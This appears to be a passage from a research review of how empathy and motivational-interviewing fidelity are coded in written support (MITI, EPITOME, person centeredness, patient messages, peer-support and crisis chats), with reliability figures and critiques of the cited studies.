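Researchers could count every utterance, but Moyers and colleagues warn that splitting text too finely makes it harder for coders to agree. The MITI's thresholds are also based on one code of each kind per volley, so a ratio based on utterances needs its own threshold. Researchers could instead treat each message as a volley even when the user hasn't replied, but this would give more codes to helpers who send each sentence as a separate message.

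Smaller units also reveal more disagreement between coders. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity* examined recordings from five trials on alcohol and drug use, coded with the MISC, and found that reliability was generally higher for session totals than for individual utterances. Errors can cancel out in a total. If one coder marks reflections in the first and third messages and another marks them in the second and fourth, both report two reflections but disagree about all four messages. The ICCs for spoken sessions in the previous section are for totals, so they probably overstate how well coders would agree about one written reply.

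### Segments and delays

The 20-minute segment has no obvious equivalent in chat. Syed and colleagues studied text sessions on a peer-support platform that lasted about an hour and contained about 123 messages on average, 61 of them from the helper. At an even pace, 20 minutes would contain about 41 messages, about 20 of them from the helper. Under the volley rule, those 20 messages could receive at most 20 reflection codes, and fewer if the helper often sent several messages in a row.

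Researchers could instead use a fixed number of messages or words, but they would have to find out how much text raters need to form an overall impression. Some written exchanges may be too short for global ratings. For example, a patient's question to a clinic and the clinician's answer might take two minutes to read, even if they were written a day apart.

Rules that depend on time are harder to apply when messages are delayed. Under the MITI, permission to give advice must come close to the advice, and it can cover the next several minutes of conversation. If a user agrees to hear suggestions on Monday and the helper sends one on Wednesday, it is unclear whether the permission still holds. Coders also don't code remarks about a previous session, such as "Last week you mentioned you were really tired." In a message thread that runs for months, someone has to decide where one session ends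 and the next begins so that coders can tell a late reflection from a remark about a previous session.

Silence is also harder to interpret in writing. In a consulting room, a clinician who says nothing after a patient describes a problem has probably ignored it. A clinician who doesn't reply to a written message may not have seen it, or may have phoned the patient instead.

### A workbook in the counsellor's role

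*Review of the integrity of a Self Administered Motivational Instrument* (Duffy, McCaig and colleagues, 2018) used the MITI on a text with no human interviewer. The Self-Administered Motivational Instrument (SAMI) is an electronic workbook that asks students to review how they study, with open questions and unfinished sentences about the benefits and drawbacks of carrying on as they are. Of 33 nursing students invited, 25 returned a workbook, which took about half an hour to complete.

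Three university teachers, two of whom had used the MITI before, read six completed SAMI workbooks and treated the printed questions as the counsellor's speech. They used the five global ratings from MITI version 3.1.1, in which a score of 4 counts as competent, and left out the behaviour counts. They gave the SAMI 5 for Evocation, Autonomy/Support and Direction, 4 for Collaboration and 3 for Empathy. These scores average 4.4, although the abstract says the average exceeded 4.5.

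The raters scored the workbook separately and then negotiated one set of scores, so the study reports no reliability figure. An ICC would have been meaningless anyway, because every student received the same questions, which left only one "counsellor" to rate.

The raters also based the top mark for Autonomy/Support partly on how much the students' answers varied, even though the MITI rates only the interviewer's conduct.

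Duffy and colleagues attribute the lower Empathy score to the workbook having no way to check whether a student has been understood. One student, asked for reasons to change, wrote "I'm not sure", and the workbook could not follow up. Even a 3 looks generous by the current manual's anchors, because a fixed list of questions can't respond to what a student writes. The SAMI was still rated competent overall, because its good questions earned high scores on the other scales and averaging hid the weakness in empathy.

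### Motivational interviewing codes on live chat

CASAA lists translations of the MITI 4.2 into eight languages, but a brief search found no version of the MITI or MISC validated on live chat or text messages. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the 4.2.1 manual to transcripts from language models, but using a scheme on text doesn't establish that its scores mean the same thing as they do for speech.

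*Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) comes closest to a chat version of the MITI. The researchers labelled 14,797 utterances by volunteer listeners in 734 conversations on the support site 7 Cups. They based their 17 categories on the MITI, but separated open from closed questions, used a single category for reflections, and added categories for things the MITI leaves uncoded, such as greetings, support, personal disclosure and chit-chat. They also allowed up to three labels per utterance, whereas the MITI allows only one.

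Agreement varied widely by category:

| Category | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Open Question | 0.95 |
| Closed Question | 0.87 |
| Support | 0.84 |
| Affirm | 0.66 |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | 0.67 |
| Reflection | 0.59 |
| Persuade | 0.42 |

Annotators recognised questions easily but agreed much less on reflections, even though they did not have to decide whether a reflection was simple or complex. Persuade had the lowest alpha of all 17 categories, which is consistent with the trouble coders of spoken sessions have with non-adherent conduct. Giving Information had a perfect alpha of 1, which is odd because the MITI treats information and persuasion as neighbouring codes that coders may confuse, so one would expect disagreement about persuasion to affect both.

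The labels also show why the MITI's thresholds may not carry over. The dataset has 1,697 reflection labels and 4,463 question labels, a ratio of about 0.4:1, well below the MITI's 1:1 threshold for "fair". The listeners may have asked too many questions, but the researchers counted labels on individual utterances, and nobody has established what ratio is good for volunteers in a chat.

*Delivery of Smoking Cessation Treatment via Live Chat* used a simpler method, recording whether each of three skills appeared anywhere in a chat. In 100 randomly selected chats, coders found open questions in 76%, affirmations in 47% and reflective listening in 38%. Coding for presence avoids having to decide where a volley ends, but a chat with one passing reflection scores the same as one with ten good ones.

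### Text messages in a diabetes programme

Other researchers built or adapted schemes around the kind of writing they wanted to study. In *An mHealth Intervention for Persons with Diabetes Type 2*, Nes, van Dulmen and colleagues (2018) checked the fidelity of written feedback based on acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which helps people act on their values even when they have difficult thoughts and feelings. Participants filled in diaries on a mobile phone three times a day, and a nurse trained in ACT replied with personal feedback on weekdays for the first month and then weekly for two more months. A research coordinator approved each message before the participant could read it, which would be impossible in a live conversation.

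The researchers divided all 251 feedback messages to the 11 people who completed the programme into 722 text segments. Each segment serves one purpose and can be anything from a short sign-off to a long paragraph that explains something, makes a suggestion and asks a question. Coders gave each segment one of 12 codes. Six were for ACT processes and six for motivation and communication, including one for empathic statements.

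Two researchers independently coded 336 segments sent to six of the participants. They agreed on 291, or 86.6%, against 13.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.85. This kappa is high, but it only measures agreement on labels, because someone had already marked out the segments. Coders who also had to divide the messages into segments might agree less.

They also agreed much less about empathy than the overall figure suggests. One coder marked 12 segments as empathic statements and the other marked 23, but they agreed on only 11 of the 24 segments that at least one of them had marked. Treated as a yes-or-no code, empathic statements have a kappa of about 0.61. In seven of the 13 disagreements, one coder marked empathy and the other marked behavioural support, which includes praise and encouragement. Agreement was lower still on "contact with the present moment", an ACT process,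 which one coder used nine times and the other once.

The paper's example of an empathic statement casts doubt on what the empathy code measures. The codebook defines an empathic statement as one that recognises the patient's experiences and feelings with understanding and respect. But in the example, the writer invites the patient to write in with any questions and wishes them a nice day, which is friendly but doesn't recognise any experience or feeling. If the coders treated other polite closings in the same way, some of the 66 statements coded as empathic in the full set of messages may be little more than polite.

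### Secure messages and the empathic opportunity

*Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* (Shetty, Gregor and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Empathic Communication Coding System, a scheme for face-to-face medical visits, to the messages that patients send to their doctors online. In the original scheme, coders first look for an "empathic opportunity", which is a patient's statement of emotion, progress (such as feeling better) or challenge (such as pain or difficulty getting an appointment). They then rate the clinician's response. A reply to a simple request for a form therefore doesn't count as a failure of empathy, because the request contains no empathic opportunity.

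The researchers took their messages from family practices in Pennsylvania. They first worked through 500 patient messages in batches, revising the definitions as they went. They removed one of the original six response levels, "perfunctory recognition", because it depends on behaviour such as facing away from the patient while giving an automatic reply. They also stopped rating the intensity of empathic opportunities because they found it too difficult to judge from text.

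In return, they added written cues such as capital letters, exclamation marks and "ugh", which could count as signs of anger or frustration. These cues help coders recognise emotion that a patient doesn't name, but they can mislead. An exclamation mark may also express delight, and some people type everything in capitals.

These are the five remaining levels, with invented responses to the user who has stopped taking their tablets:

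| Level | Invented response | Share of 483 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: ignores or contradicts the patient | "Your blood test form is ready." | 1.0% |
| Implicit recognition: responds only to something peripheral | "Please book an appointment." | 10.8% |
| Acknowledgment: addresses the problem directly | "When did you take the last one?" | 67.9% |
| Confirmation: treats the patient's experience as legitimate | "I'm sorry you've had to ask three times." | 13.0% |
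| Shared feeling or experience | "I'm frustrated about this too." | 0.2% |

The remaining 7% were notices that staff had forwarded the message or that the clinician was away, which the researchers coded separately.

They also chose not to count silence as denial. Of 576 patient messages with an empathic opportunity, 130 got no direct reply in the same thread. The researchers checked the records for 30 of these. In nine cases the patient probably didn't need an answer, in seven the clinic had responded another way, such as by phoning, and in six a clinician had replied in another thread. They found no explanation for the other eight. A coder with only the transcript could not have told these cases apart.

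Two coders tested the final scheme on another 100 patient messages and the replies to them. Kappa was 0.77 for empathic opportunities and 0.91 for response levels, both above the researchers' target of 0.75. The kappa for response levels is probably based on far fewer than 100 replies, because coders rated only replies to messages with an empathic opportunity. If this batch resembled the full sample, it contained about 44 rated replies, with some 30 acknowledgments and perhaps none at the lowest or highest level. The result therefore supports the distinction between the common levels but provides almost no evidence about the rare ones.

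Another difference from the MITI is that the scheme's confirmation level includes sympathy, reassurance and good wishes, which MITI coders keep separate from empathy. Under the adapted scheme, Reply A would probably count as confirmation because it says "I'm so sorry". Reply B restates the problem and asks a follow-up question, which both fall under the lower level of acknowledgment. Reply B would therefore get the lower score even though it shows more understanding. Shetty and colleagues set this standard for primary care, where patients often want a quick answer and a sympathetic phrase is more than the task requires. They suggest that mental health care may need stricter criteria, with credit for drawing out the patient's story through questions and reflective listening.

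## How do the empathy frameworks built for written support work?

Sharma and colleagues built EPITOME ("empathy in text-based, asynchronous mental health conversations") to score empathy in exchanges on peer-support sites. Most people who answer posts there have no training in counselling, and an answer may be a single sentence. The exchanges are asynchronous, meaning the two people don't have to be online at the same time, so an answer may come hours after the post.

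EPITOME, a framework developed with clinical psychologists, adapts older scales. Truax and Carkhuff's 1967 scale covers only whether a therapist communicates an understanding of the client. Later scales by Davis and by Watson and colleagues also cover the emotions a listener expresses. EPITOME covers both and divides them into three kinds of content that a rater looks for in each response.

### Three mechanisms and three levels

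Sharma and colleagues call these kinds of content "communication mechanisms". For each one, the rater scores the response 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The examples below are theirs, and all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Mechanism | What the rater looks for | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern felt by the supporter | Hints at the emotion: "Everything will be fine" | Names the emotion: "I feel really sad for you" |
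| Interpretations | Understanding of the seeker's feelings or experiences | Only claims to understand: "I understand how you feel" | Says what the supporter has understood: "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Attempts to find out about feelings or experiences not in the post | Generic: "What happened?" | Specific, and names what the supporter is asking about: "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

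Supporters also get a 2 for Interpretations if they show understanding by describing a similar experience of their own. A response that contains only advice, only factual information, or abuse gets 0 on all three mechanisms. Adding the levels gives a total from 0 to 6.

For every mechanism, a strong response spells out what a weak one leaves vague. This makes scores easy to check, because a rater can point to the words. But the rule measures how explicit a response is, not how accurate. If we join the three strong examples, we get "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?" This scores 6 out of 6, although it would fit many posts and shows little understanding of this one. By contrast, the anchors of the MITI's Empathy scale depend on how well the counsellor has understood the client.

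### The corpus and its raters

Raters labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and responses, 7,062 from TalkLife and 3,081 from 55 Reddit forums on mental health. The levels were spread very unevenly:

| Mechanism | Site | None | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | TalkLife | 51.8% | 41.7% | 6.5% |
| | Reddit | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
| Interpretations | TalkLife | 78.3% | 2.5% | 19.1% |
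| | Reddit | 53.4% | 3.7% | 42.9% |
| Explorations | TalkLife | 72.7% | 10.9% | 16.4% |
| | Reddit | 84.4% | 3.4% | 12.2% |

Supporters who express warmth usually only hint at it, while those who express understanding nearly always say what they have understood. A "weak" rating is therefore common for warmth but rare for understanding, and a total score that gives one point for either counts them equally.

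Raters first checked that the post was about a mental health issue, then answered a question about each mechanism. For Emotional Reactions and Explorations, the possible answers matched the three levels. For Interpretations, they answered yes or no. If they answered yes, they also marked whether the response guessed at the seeker's feelings, paraphrased them, or mentioned or described similar experiences. Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they converted these marks into weak and strong levels.

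A "rationale" is the set of words that a rater highlighted to justify a score. In "That must be terrible! I'm here for you", for example, the first sentence is the rationale for a strong interpretation. When two raters disagree, their rationales can show whether they read the same words differently or one of them overlooked something.

Besides the phone call and practice posts described earlier, raters worked through ten examples with automatic feedback. Each rater then coded 20 exchanges, which the researchers checked by hand, and they dropped two raters at this stage. They later spot-checked each remaining rater at least twice, with 20 or more posts each time.

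Every pair of raters had more than 50 posts in common, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.69 across the pairs. Sharma and colleagues note that this is higher than the roughly 0.60 from earlier work on face-to-face therapy. However, they give one kappa for the whole framework instead of one for each mechanism, so agreement could be poor on rare labels such as weak interpretations. Kumar and colleagues have since had experts re-rate EPITOME data, which a later section covers.

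### Why EPITOME and the MITI disagree about warmth

Here are the likely EPITOME scores for the two replies to the user who has stopped taking their tablets:

| Mechanism | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | 2 ("I'm so sorry") | 0 |
| Interpretations | 2 ("that sounds really frustrating") | 2 ("still feel unheard") |
| Explorations | 0 | 2, or 1 from a strict rater |
| Total | 4 | 4 or 3 |

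It is unclear how to score Reply B's question, "What was happening when you decided to stop?", because it asks about a specific event but doesn't name a feeling. Depending on the rater's decision, Reply B either ties with Reply A or scores lower.

Reply B did better under the MITI, partly because Reply A's instruction counted as Persuade. EPITOME has no penalty for advice, so Reply A would score 4 with or without the instruction.

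The schemes also differ in how they score warmth. If Reply B had begun with "I'm so sorry", its EPITOME total would be two points higher, making it 6 if the question counts as strong. Its MITI scores wouldn't change, because the MITI excludes sympathy from both the counts and the Empathy rating. Ranking helpers by EPITOME totals would therefore encourage them to say sorry more often than ranking them by the MITI's Empathy scale, which gives them no such incentive.

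Both definitions are defensible. Sharma and colleagues cite research suggesting that expressions of warmth help build rapport. Stated warmth may also matter more in writing, where the reader can't hear a kind voice. But the two schemes use "empathy" to mean different things, so researchers who report an "empathy score" need to say which scheme they used.

One solution is to report EPITOME's mechanisms separately. Without Emotional Reactions, Reply A scores 2 and Reply B scores 3 or 4, which is the order expected under the MITI. But both replies still score 2 on Interpretations, even though Reply A guesses that the situation is frustrating and Reply B gives a much closer account of what the user wrote.

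### Empathy on TalkLife

Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier on the labelled pairs so that they could study more exchanges than raters could read. It used two copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, one to process the post and the other to process the response. On TalkLife, it chose the right level for 80% to 88% of test responses, depending on the mechanism. The highest figure, 88% for Interpretations, is only 9 percentage points above the 79% that a program would have scored by always answering "none".

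When the researchers removed the seeker's post, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on each mechanism, so the classifier relied mostly on the response. It also sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" in a response full of instructions, which is roughly the form of Reply A. Researchers can now prompt a language model to do this classification, but the findings about TalkLife depend on the older classifier.

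They applied it to 235,000 exchanges about mental health problems, and the average total was 1.09 out of 6. The raters' own labels for the TalkLife corpus average about 1.4, so classifier error doesn't fully explain the low result. Scores for Emotional Reactions fell by 36% over three years, while the other two mechanisms barely changed. The researchers concluded that most supporters don't learn empathy on their own through practice. They found the same trend in users who joined in different years and in frequent and occasional supporters, so turnover is an unlikely explanation, but supporters may have become less inclined to state their sympathy explicitly.

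Seekers gave 45% more likes to responses with strong empathy than to those with none. They were 79% more likely to follow a supporter within 24 hours if the response scored at least 1 in total. Responses with strong exploration got 44% fewer likes than those with none, but 47% more replies, presumably because people answer a question instead of liking it. A site that used likes to find its best supporters would therefore undervalue those who ask good questions. None of these comparisons shows that empathy caused the reaction, since friendly seekers may attract warmer responses and also give more likes.

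In a small demonstration, three computer science students used feedback based on EPITOME to rewrite responses that the classifier had scored low. The average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0. One original response recommended meditation for anxiety. In the rewrite, the student claims to have had the same struggle, says it "pains" them to hear about it, and asks, "Have you considered trying meditation?" Sharma and colleagues count this question as a strong exploration, but it doesn't meet their own definition, because it repeats the original advice as a question and doesn't ask about the seeker's feelings or experiences.

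### Verbal Person Centeredness

Researchers were coding comforting messages long before peer-support sites existed. In the early 1980s the communication researcher Brant Burleson tested and standardised a hierarchy that Applegate had developed. Zdybel's *Emotional Support* (2015) describes this hierarchy, which ranks messages by Verbal Person Centeredness, the extent to which a message acknowledges a distressed person's feelings, treats them as legitimate and helps the person make sense of them.

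Burleson collected messages by describing a situation and asking people what they would say. In one, everyone in the class has been invited to a birthday party except the speaker's best friend. He sorted the answers into three levels with three steps each. The replies below are invented and address the user who has stopped taking their tablets:

| Level | Step | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
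| Low: denies the person's perspective | 1 | Condemns the feelings | "It's childish to give up over this." |
| | 2 | Says the feelings aren't justified | "It's only a delay, nothing to get upset about." |
| | 3 | Ignores the feelings | "They've helped you before, so be glad of that." |
| Moderate: recognises it implicitly | 4 | Distracts | "Let's talk about your weekend instead." |
| | 5 | Acknowledges the feelings but doesn't help with them | "I'm sorry you're fed up." |
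| | 6 | Explains the situation but not the feelings | "They've probably been short of staff." |
| High: recognises it explicitly | 7 | Names and accepts the feelings | "I know you feel ignored, but I'm here now." |
| | 8 | Also explains the feelings | "You asked three times and nobody answered. That would hurt anyone." |
| | 9 | Puts the feelings in a wider context | "Being ignored hurts, and it can make everything else seem pointless for a while." |

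Reply A's first sentence is probably step 5, though it could be step 7 because it names a feeling. The two steps are similar. One of Burleson's examples for step 5 includes "I am sorry you feel bad", and the one for step 7 begins "I know you feel bad". Reply A's instruction belongs to the low level, which includes telling people how they should act. Reply B fits step 7 or 8 because it connects the user's sense of being unheard with having asked three times, so it ranks above Reply A, as it does under the MITI. A simple expression of warmth such as "I'm so sorry" falls in the middle of this hierarchy, whereas it earns the top score for Emotional Reactions in EPITOME and nothing in the MITI.

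A higher step isn't always more helpful. Zdybel explains that the hierarchy is meant to reflect how comforting skills develop, so someone who uses a high step can presumably use the lower ones too. That person might still choose distraction if the upset is minor and likely to pass. The wording also matters less when the recipient isn't paying close attention to it. Features of the helper, such as sex or attractiveness, may then have more influence, according to a theory of Burleson's that researchers were still testing.

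Burleson's answers were single messages, but *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* studied conversations. Listeners trained to show low, moderate or high person centeredness talked with people about an upsetting event, and coders scored every utterance in 223 conversations. Only 24% of the turns in the conversations meant to be high were high-level, so averaging the turns would give a good listener a mediocre score. Turn scores and global ratings also predicted different outcomes. *Verbal Person Centeredness in Interaction* (2019) found evidence that coding conversations this way is valid, but also that people achieve person centeredness somewhat differently in conversations than in single messages.

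The framework seems usable for text. In *The Influence of Communication Modality on Verbal Person-Centered Supportive Conversations between Friends* (Youngvorst, 2018), 246 pairs of friends had a supportive conversation face to face, over Skype or by text message, at a set level of person centeredness. The helpers, the recipients and outside raters all judged the quality of support, and none of these groups rated the channels significantly differently. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for strangers on a support site, who don't already know how to read each other's messages as friends do.

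Both frameworks are still in use. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) cites person centeredness and EPITOME among the foundations for its study of how language models give support.

### Empathy and emotion on the ERAN platform

Likes are a weak measure of whether a seeker feels better. *Emotional Expression and Empathy in an Online Peer Support Platform* (Weisberg, Daniels and Bar-Kalifa, 2023) instead examined seekers' emotions, using 7,646 posts from a support platform run by the Israeli service ERAN.

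Supporters' comments were coded for four kinds of empathy. Exploration and interpretation correspond to the EPITOME mechanisms of the same names, and empathic concern is close to EPITOME's Emotional Reactions. The fourth, personal distress, is the supporter's own upset at what they have read. Seekers' posts were coded for positive emotions, "soft" negative emotions and "hard" negative emotions. Psychologists typically use "soft" for feelings such as sadness and "hard" for feelings such as anger.

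The researchers expected empathic concern, exploration and interpretation to all predict better emotions in seekers. Only empathic concern did, and the improvement was in positive emotions. Exploration and interpretation, which they group as cognitive empathy, predicted more negative emotions.

This doesn't necessarily mean that cognitive empathy made people feel worse. When a supporter asks what someone is feeling, a distressed person who answers will probably express more distress. A coder who sees only the posts can't tell whether the seeker feels worse or has become more open.

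Seekers' emotions also predicted what supporters wrote. Supporters showed more empathy of all four kinds after seekers expressed soft negative emotions, and more empathic concern but less exploration after positive ones. So when warm comments and positive posts occur together, it's hard to tell which encouraged the other. The pattern differed somewhat between anonymous peers and the professional moderator.

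### Peer-support chats and later symptoms

*What Makes Digital Support Effective?* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these studies, measured its outcome with questionnaires, so the result didn't depend on how seekers wrote. It used more than 8 million one-to-one text chats from a large peer-support platform, dating from January 2020 to May 2022. The volunteers had about an hour of compulsory training. Seekers could take two-question tests for depression and anxiety, each scored from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more frequent symptoms. The study included the 74,219 people who took the depression test at least twice and the 42,296 who took the anxiety test at least twice.

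The researchers first tested whether chatting helped at all. People who choose to chat may differ from those who don't, so they used propensity-score matching. They estimated how likely each person was to chat between two tests, based on age, first test score and past activity on the site. They then paired each period that included a chat with a period that had a similar estimated likelihood but no chat. This produced 43,249 pairs for depression and 26,224 for anxiety.

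Seekers who chatted scored 0.126 points lower for depression and 0.036 lower for anxiety than their matches. These are tiny differences on a scale of 0 to 6, although they were larger for people who started with worse symptoms. Matching can't account for anything the platform didn't record, such as whether someone was seeing a therapist.

For the volunteers' skills, Yang and colleagues had to use ordinary regression without matching, because skills vary by degree and there were too many of them. This part of the study is therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect. Classifiers scored the volunteers' messages for EPITOME's three mechanisms and seven MITI behaviours. The table shows how much higher or lower the second test score was for each increase of one standard deviation in a skill, after allowing for the first score and other factors:

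| Skill | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | 0.028 higher | 0.048 higher |
| Interpretations | Not significant | Not significant |
| Explorations | Not significant | Not significant |
| Reflection | 0.022 lower | Not significant |
| Emphasizing Autonomy | 0.020 lower | Not significant |
| Persuade with Permission | 0.022 higher | 0.033 higher |
| Giving Information | 0.019 higher | Not significant |
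| Seeking Collaboration | 0.016 higher | Not significant |
| Question | Not significant | Not significant |
| Affirm | Not significant | Not significant |

Warmth, the one mechanism that EPITOME credits and the MITI excludes, was associated with slightly worse symptoms on both tests. Yang and colleagues point out that seekers who describe worse problems probably draw more sympathy from volunteers. Their method can't test for this, so the result doesn't show that sympathy harms people. They adjusted for how negative the seeker's messages were, but measured that with a simple program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. Negative messages had a much stronger association with later depression (0.208 points) than any skill did, so even a small error in measuring negativity could account for the result for warmth.

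The EPITOME classifiers were also imperfect, and the researchers had trained them on Reddit posts, not live chat. Classification errors usually make real associations harder to detect, which might explain why Interpretations and Explorations showed none. Reflection did slightly better. It overlaps with Interpretations, but Interpretations also includes supporters' stories about themselves, such as the study's example of a volunteer whose parents had also divorced. A MITI coder wouldn't count such a story as a reflection.

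Yang and colleagues are not quite right that the results for giving information and persuading fit earlier evidence against techniques inconsistent with motivational interviewing. The MITI treats both Giving Information and Persuade with Permission as neutral, and the researchers didn't test either of its non-adherent codes.

Research on professional therapy has been more favourable to cognitive empathy. In *Association of machine learning rated supportive counseling skills with psychotherapy outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) also used machine-learning ratings and found that clients did better when therapists explored the clients' experience and expressed understanding. Therapists may use these skills better than volunteers with an hour's training, or the skills may need more than a few short chats to have an effect.

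Studies of peer support would be easier to interpret if researchers also coded what the seeker had asked for, because they could then compare responses to similar requests. *Empathy Practices in Social Media Discourse* (2026) takes a step in this direction with a framework that covers both opening posts and replies. The researchers applied it to six communities on Reddit and Stack Exchange and found that people invite and express empathy differently across platforms and communities.

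## How are crisis chats coded, and which behaviours go with better outcomes?

People who contact a crisis line may be thinking of killing themselves, so it matters whether the helper asked about suicide and whether the conversation produced a plan, as well as how much understanding the helper showed. Researchers often code all three and then compare the codes with some sign that the person was better off at the end.

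### From silent monitoring to transcripts

Before chat services existed, researchers studied crisis lines by silent monitoring, in which an observer listens to a live call without taking part and codes it. Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues monitored 2,611 calls to the US 1-800-SUICIDE network and in 2007 published an analysis of 1,431 crisis calls. Calls went better when helpers showed empathy and respect or worked through problems with the caller, but active listening made no significant difference. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, point out that an earlier study by Mishara and Daigle had favoured active listening. The two results may be compatible, because a helper can paraphrase mechanically without showing much empathy.

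RAND, a US research organisation, later produced a silent monitoring protocol that call centres can use to see where staff need more training. In centres that don't monitor or record calls, counsellors can use it to assess themselves.

Chat transcripts make coding easier because coders can reread them and a second coder can check the first coder's work months later. US crisis centres began offering chat in 2010, but Coohey and Neblett (2020) wrote in *Assessing crisis chat visitors capacity to regulate thoughts* that little was still known about what happens in these chats or whether visitors benefit.

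### The Lifeline Crisis Chat form

*Lifeline Crisis Chat* (Lake, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2022) adapted a silent monitoring form for written conversations. Coders applied it to 1,034 chats that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's network handled in 2015. They recorded what the visitor disclosed about suicide risk and whether the counsellor built rapport, worked on the problem and assessed the risk.

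Visitors had also filled in an automatic survey before the chat, which let the researchers check the transcripts against something written independently of the counsellor. In 869 of the chats (84%), the visitor had reported current or recent suicidal thoughts in the survey. This is what *Lifeline Crisis Chat* reports for those 869:

| Counsellor behaviour | Share of chats | Chats without it |
|---|---|---|
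| Building rapport | 93.3% | About 58 |
| Problem-solving | 70.1% | About 260 |
| Assessing suicide risk | 67.7% | About 281 |

Lake and colleagues conclude that services need to do more to ensure that counsellors assess risk in every chat, although some of the 281 visitors in the last row may have left early or described their risk without being asked. How often counsellors assessed risk, and how much the transcript contained about it, also varied with the visitor's survey answer. A coder who sees only the transcript may therefore underestimate how many visitors are suicidal.

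The rapport item can't do much to distinguish good chats from mediocre ones if counsellors pass it in 93% of chats. Its kappa will also tend to be low, as with any code that nearly always gets the same answer. At the frequencies in the table, two raters who agreed on 95% of chats would have a kappa of about 0.60 for rapport but 0.89 for risk assessment. A single kappa for the whole form would not show this difference.

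In the invented exchange about the tablets, both replies would probably count as building rapport, and Reply A would also get credit for problem-solving because it tells the user to call a doctor. Neither would pass the risk item, because the user wrote "what's the point" and neither helper asks whether they meant suicide.

### Outcomes judged from the transcript

Some researchers have coders judge the outcome from what the visitor writes.

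In *Evaluation of the 113Online Suicide Prevention Crisis Chat Service*, Mokkenstorm, Eikelenboom and colleagues (2017) used measures from telephone research to code how visitors' emotional states changed during 526 chats on a Dutch service. For each state, the most common result was no change (43.2% to 64.2% of visitors), and few visitors got worse. Cox and colleagues cite this study as linking both active listening and collaborative problem-solving with better outcomes. But the coding of suicidal ambivalence, the mixture of wanting to die and wanting to live, was missing for nearly two-thirds of visitors, because coders can track it only if the visitor writes about it at both the start and the end of the chat. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether visitors became less suicidal.

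Cox and colleagues coded 269 chats with suicidal adults from a crisis centre in British Columbia to see when counsellors listened and when they turned to problem-solving. They gave each clause or unit of meaning one of 21 codes adapted from the Helping Skills System, psychologist Clara Hill's list of helper behaviours. They then grouped the codes into two styles. Active listening included reflections, restatements and reassurance, while problem-solving included direct guidance, information and closed questions. For every counsellor turn, they calculated the percentage of each style. Reply A would be about half listening (the apology and the remark about frustration) and half problem-solving (the two instructions). Reply B would be all listening.

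Coders agreed very well on the two styles, with a kappa of 0.91 on 15% of the chats. That doesn't establish agreement on the 21 codes, because one coder could mark a restatement where another marked a reflection of feeling, and both would still choose "listening".

Two research assistants also judged the outcome of every chat. A chat was "resolved" if the client had clearly improved, for example by becoming less distressed or less suicidal. It was "unresolved" if suicidal thoughts or distress had clearly not eased, or if the client turned down a referral, said the chat hadn't helped, or left despite the counsellor's protests. Agreement between the two coders was high (kappa = 0.875). But the researchers kept only chats that fitted one of these categories, and agreement would probably be lower if coders also had to rate chats in which the client seemed slightly better.

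Of the 269 chats, 202 were resolved and 67 were unresolved. Counsellors spent 63% of their effort on listening in resolved chats and 67% in unresolved ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Changes from turn to turn within chats accounted for 94% of the variance in helping style, and differences between chats accounted for only 6%, so a single score for a whole chat misses most of that variation.

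Resolved and unresolved chats both began with over 80% listening and moved towards problem-solving. According to the fitted curves, this shift continued to the end in resolved chats, but in unresolved chats it stalled and counsellors turned back towards listening at about turn 60. Cox and colleagues suggest that these counsellors may have moved too fast, noticed that the relationship was strained, and tried to repair it.

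The evidence for the late reversal is weak, although the explanation is plausible. Unresolved chats averaged 29.6 turns, with a standard deviation of 14.4, so few can have reached turn 60. The researchers also fitted a quadratic curve to these chats, and a quadratic curve that flattens out must eventually reverse direction, whatever the counsellors did. At turn 30, close to the average length, the two curves are much closer together, with listening at about 46% in resolved chats and 51% in unresolved ones. These percentages are reconstructed from the published coefficients and end points.

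The codes and the outcome also overlap. Offering a referral tends to count as problem-solving, and turning one down makes a chat unresolved. A client who is willing to discuss a plan lets the counsellor do more problem-solving and is also more likely to end up resolved. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that clients surely influence both. They took the useful precaution of having coders rate helping styles and outcomes on different chats, so that no coder's view of a chat's ending affected how they coded the same counsellor's replies.

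For an earlier thesis, *Exploring crisis counsellor helping styles in online crisis counselling*, Kotlarczyk (2018) coded 100 chats for the same two styles and for unhelpful behaviour. She coded the visitor's mood, suicide risk and suicidal thoughts as separate outcomes. Unhelpful behaviour went with a lack of improvement. This is a reason to keep codes for bad practice even though raters of motivational interviewing often disagree about them. Still, a visitor who rejects every suggestion may also be more likely to provoke an unhelpful reply.

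### Outcomes from helpline users

Three studies of helplines, two of them mainly for young people, came to different conclusions about what works.

In *Texting for help*, Sindahl, Cote and colleagues studied a Danish helpline for children. Of 6,060 text sessions, 444 concerned suicide, and the researchers analysed the 102 of these that the child had rated at the end. They coded the counsellors' behaviour and compared it with the session's impact on the child. The impact tended to be better when counsellors showed empathy, discussed the child's feelings or urged the child to confide in somebody, and worse when they set boundaries. Immediately after the session, 35.9% of the suicidal children felt better. At a follow-up two weeks later, 23.9% reported feeling better but 37.0% felt worse. A good rating at the end of a chat therefore doesn't show that a child will be all right two weeks later.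 The worsening doesn't show that texting harmed the children, since nobody knows how they would have felt without it.

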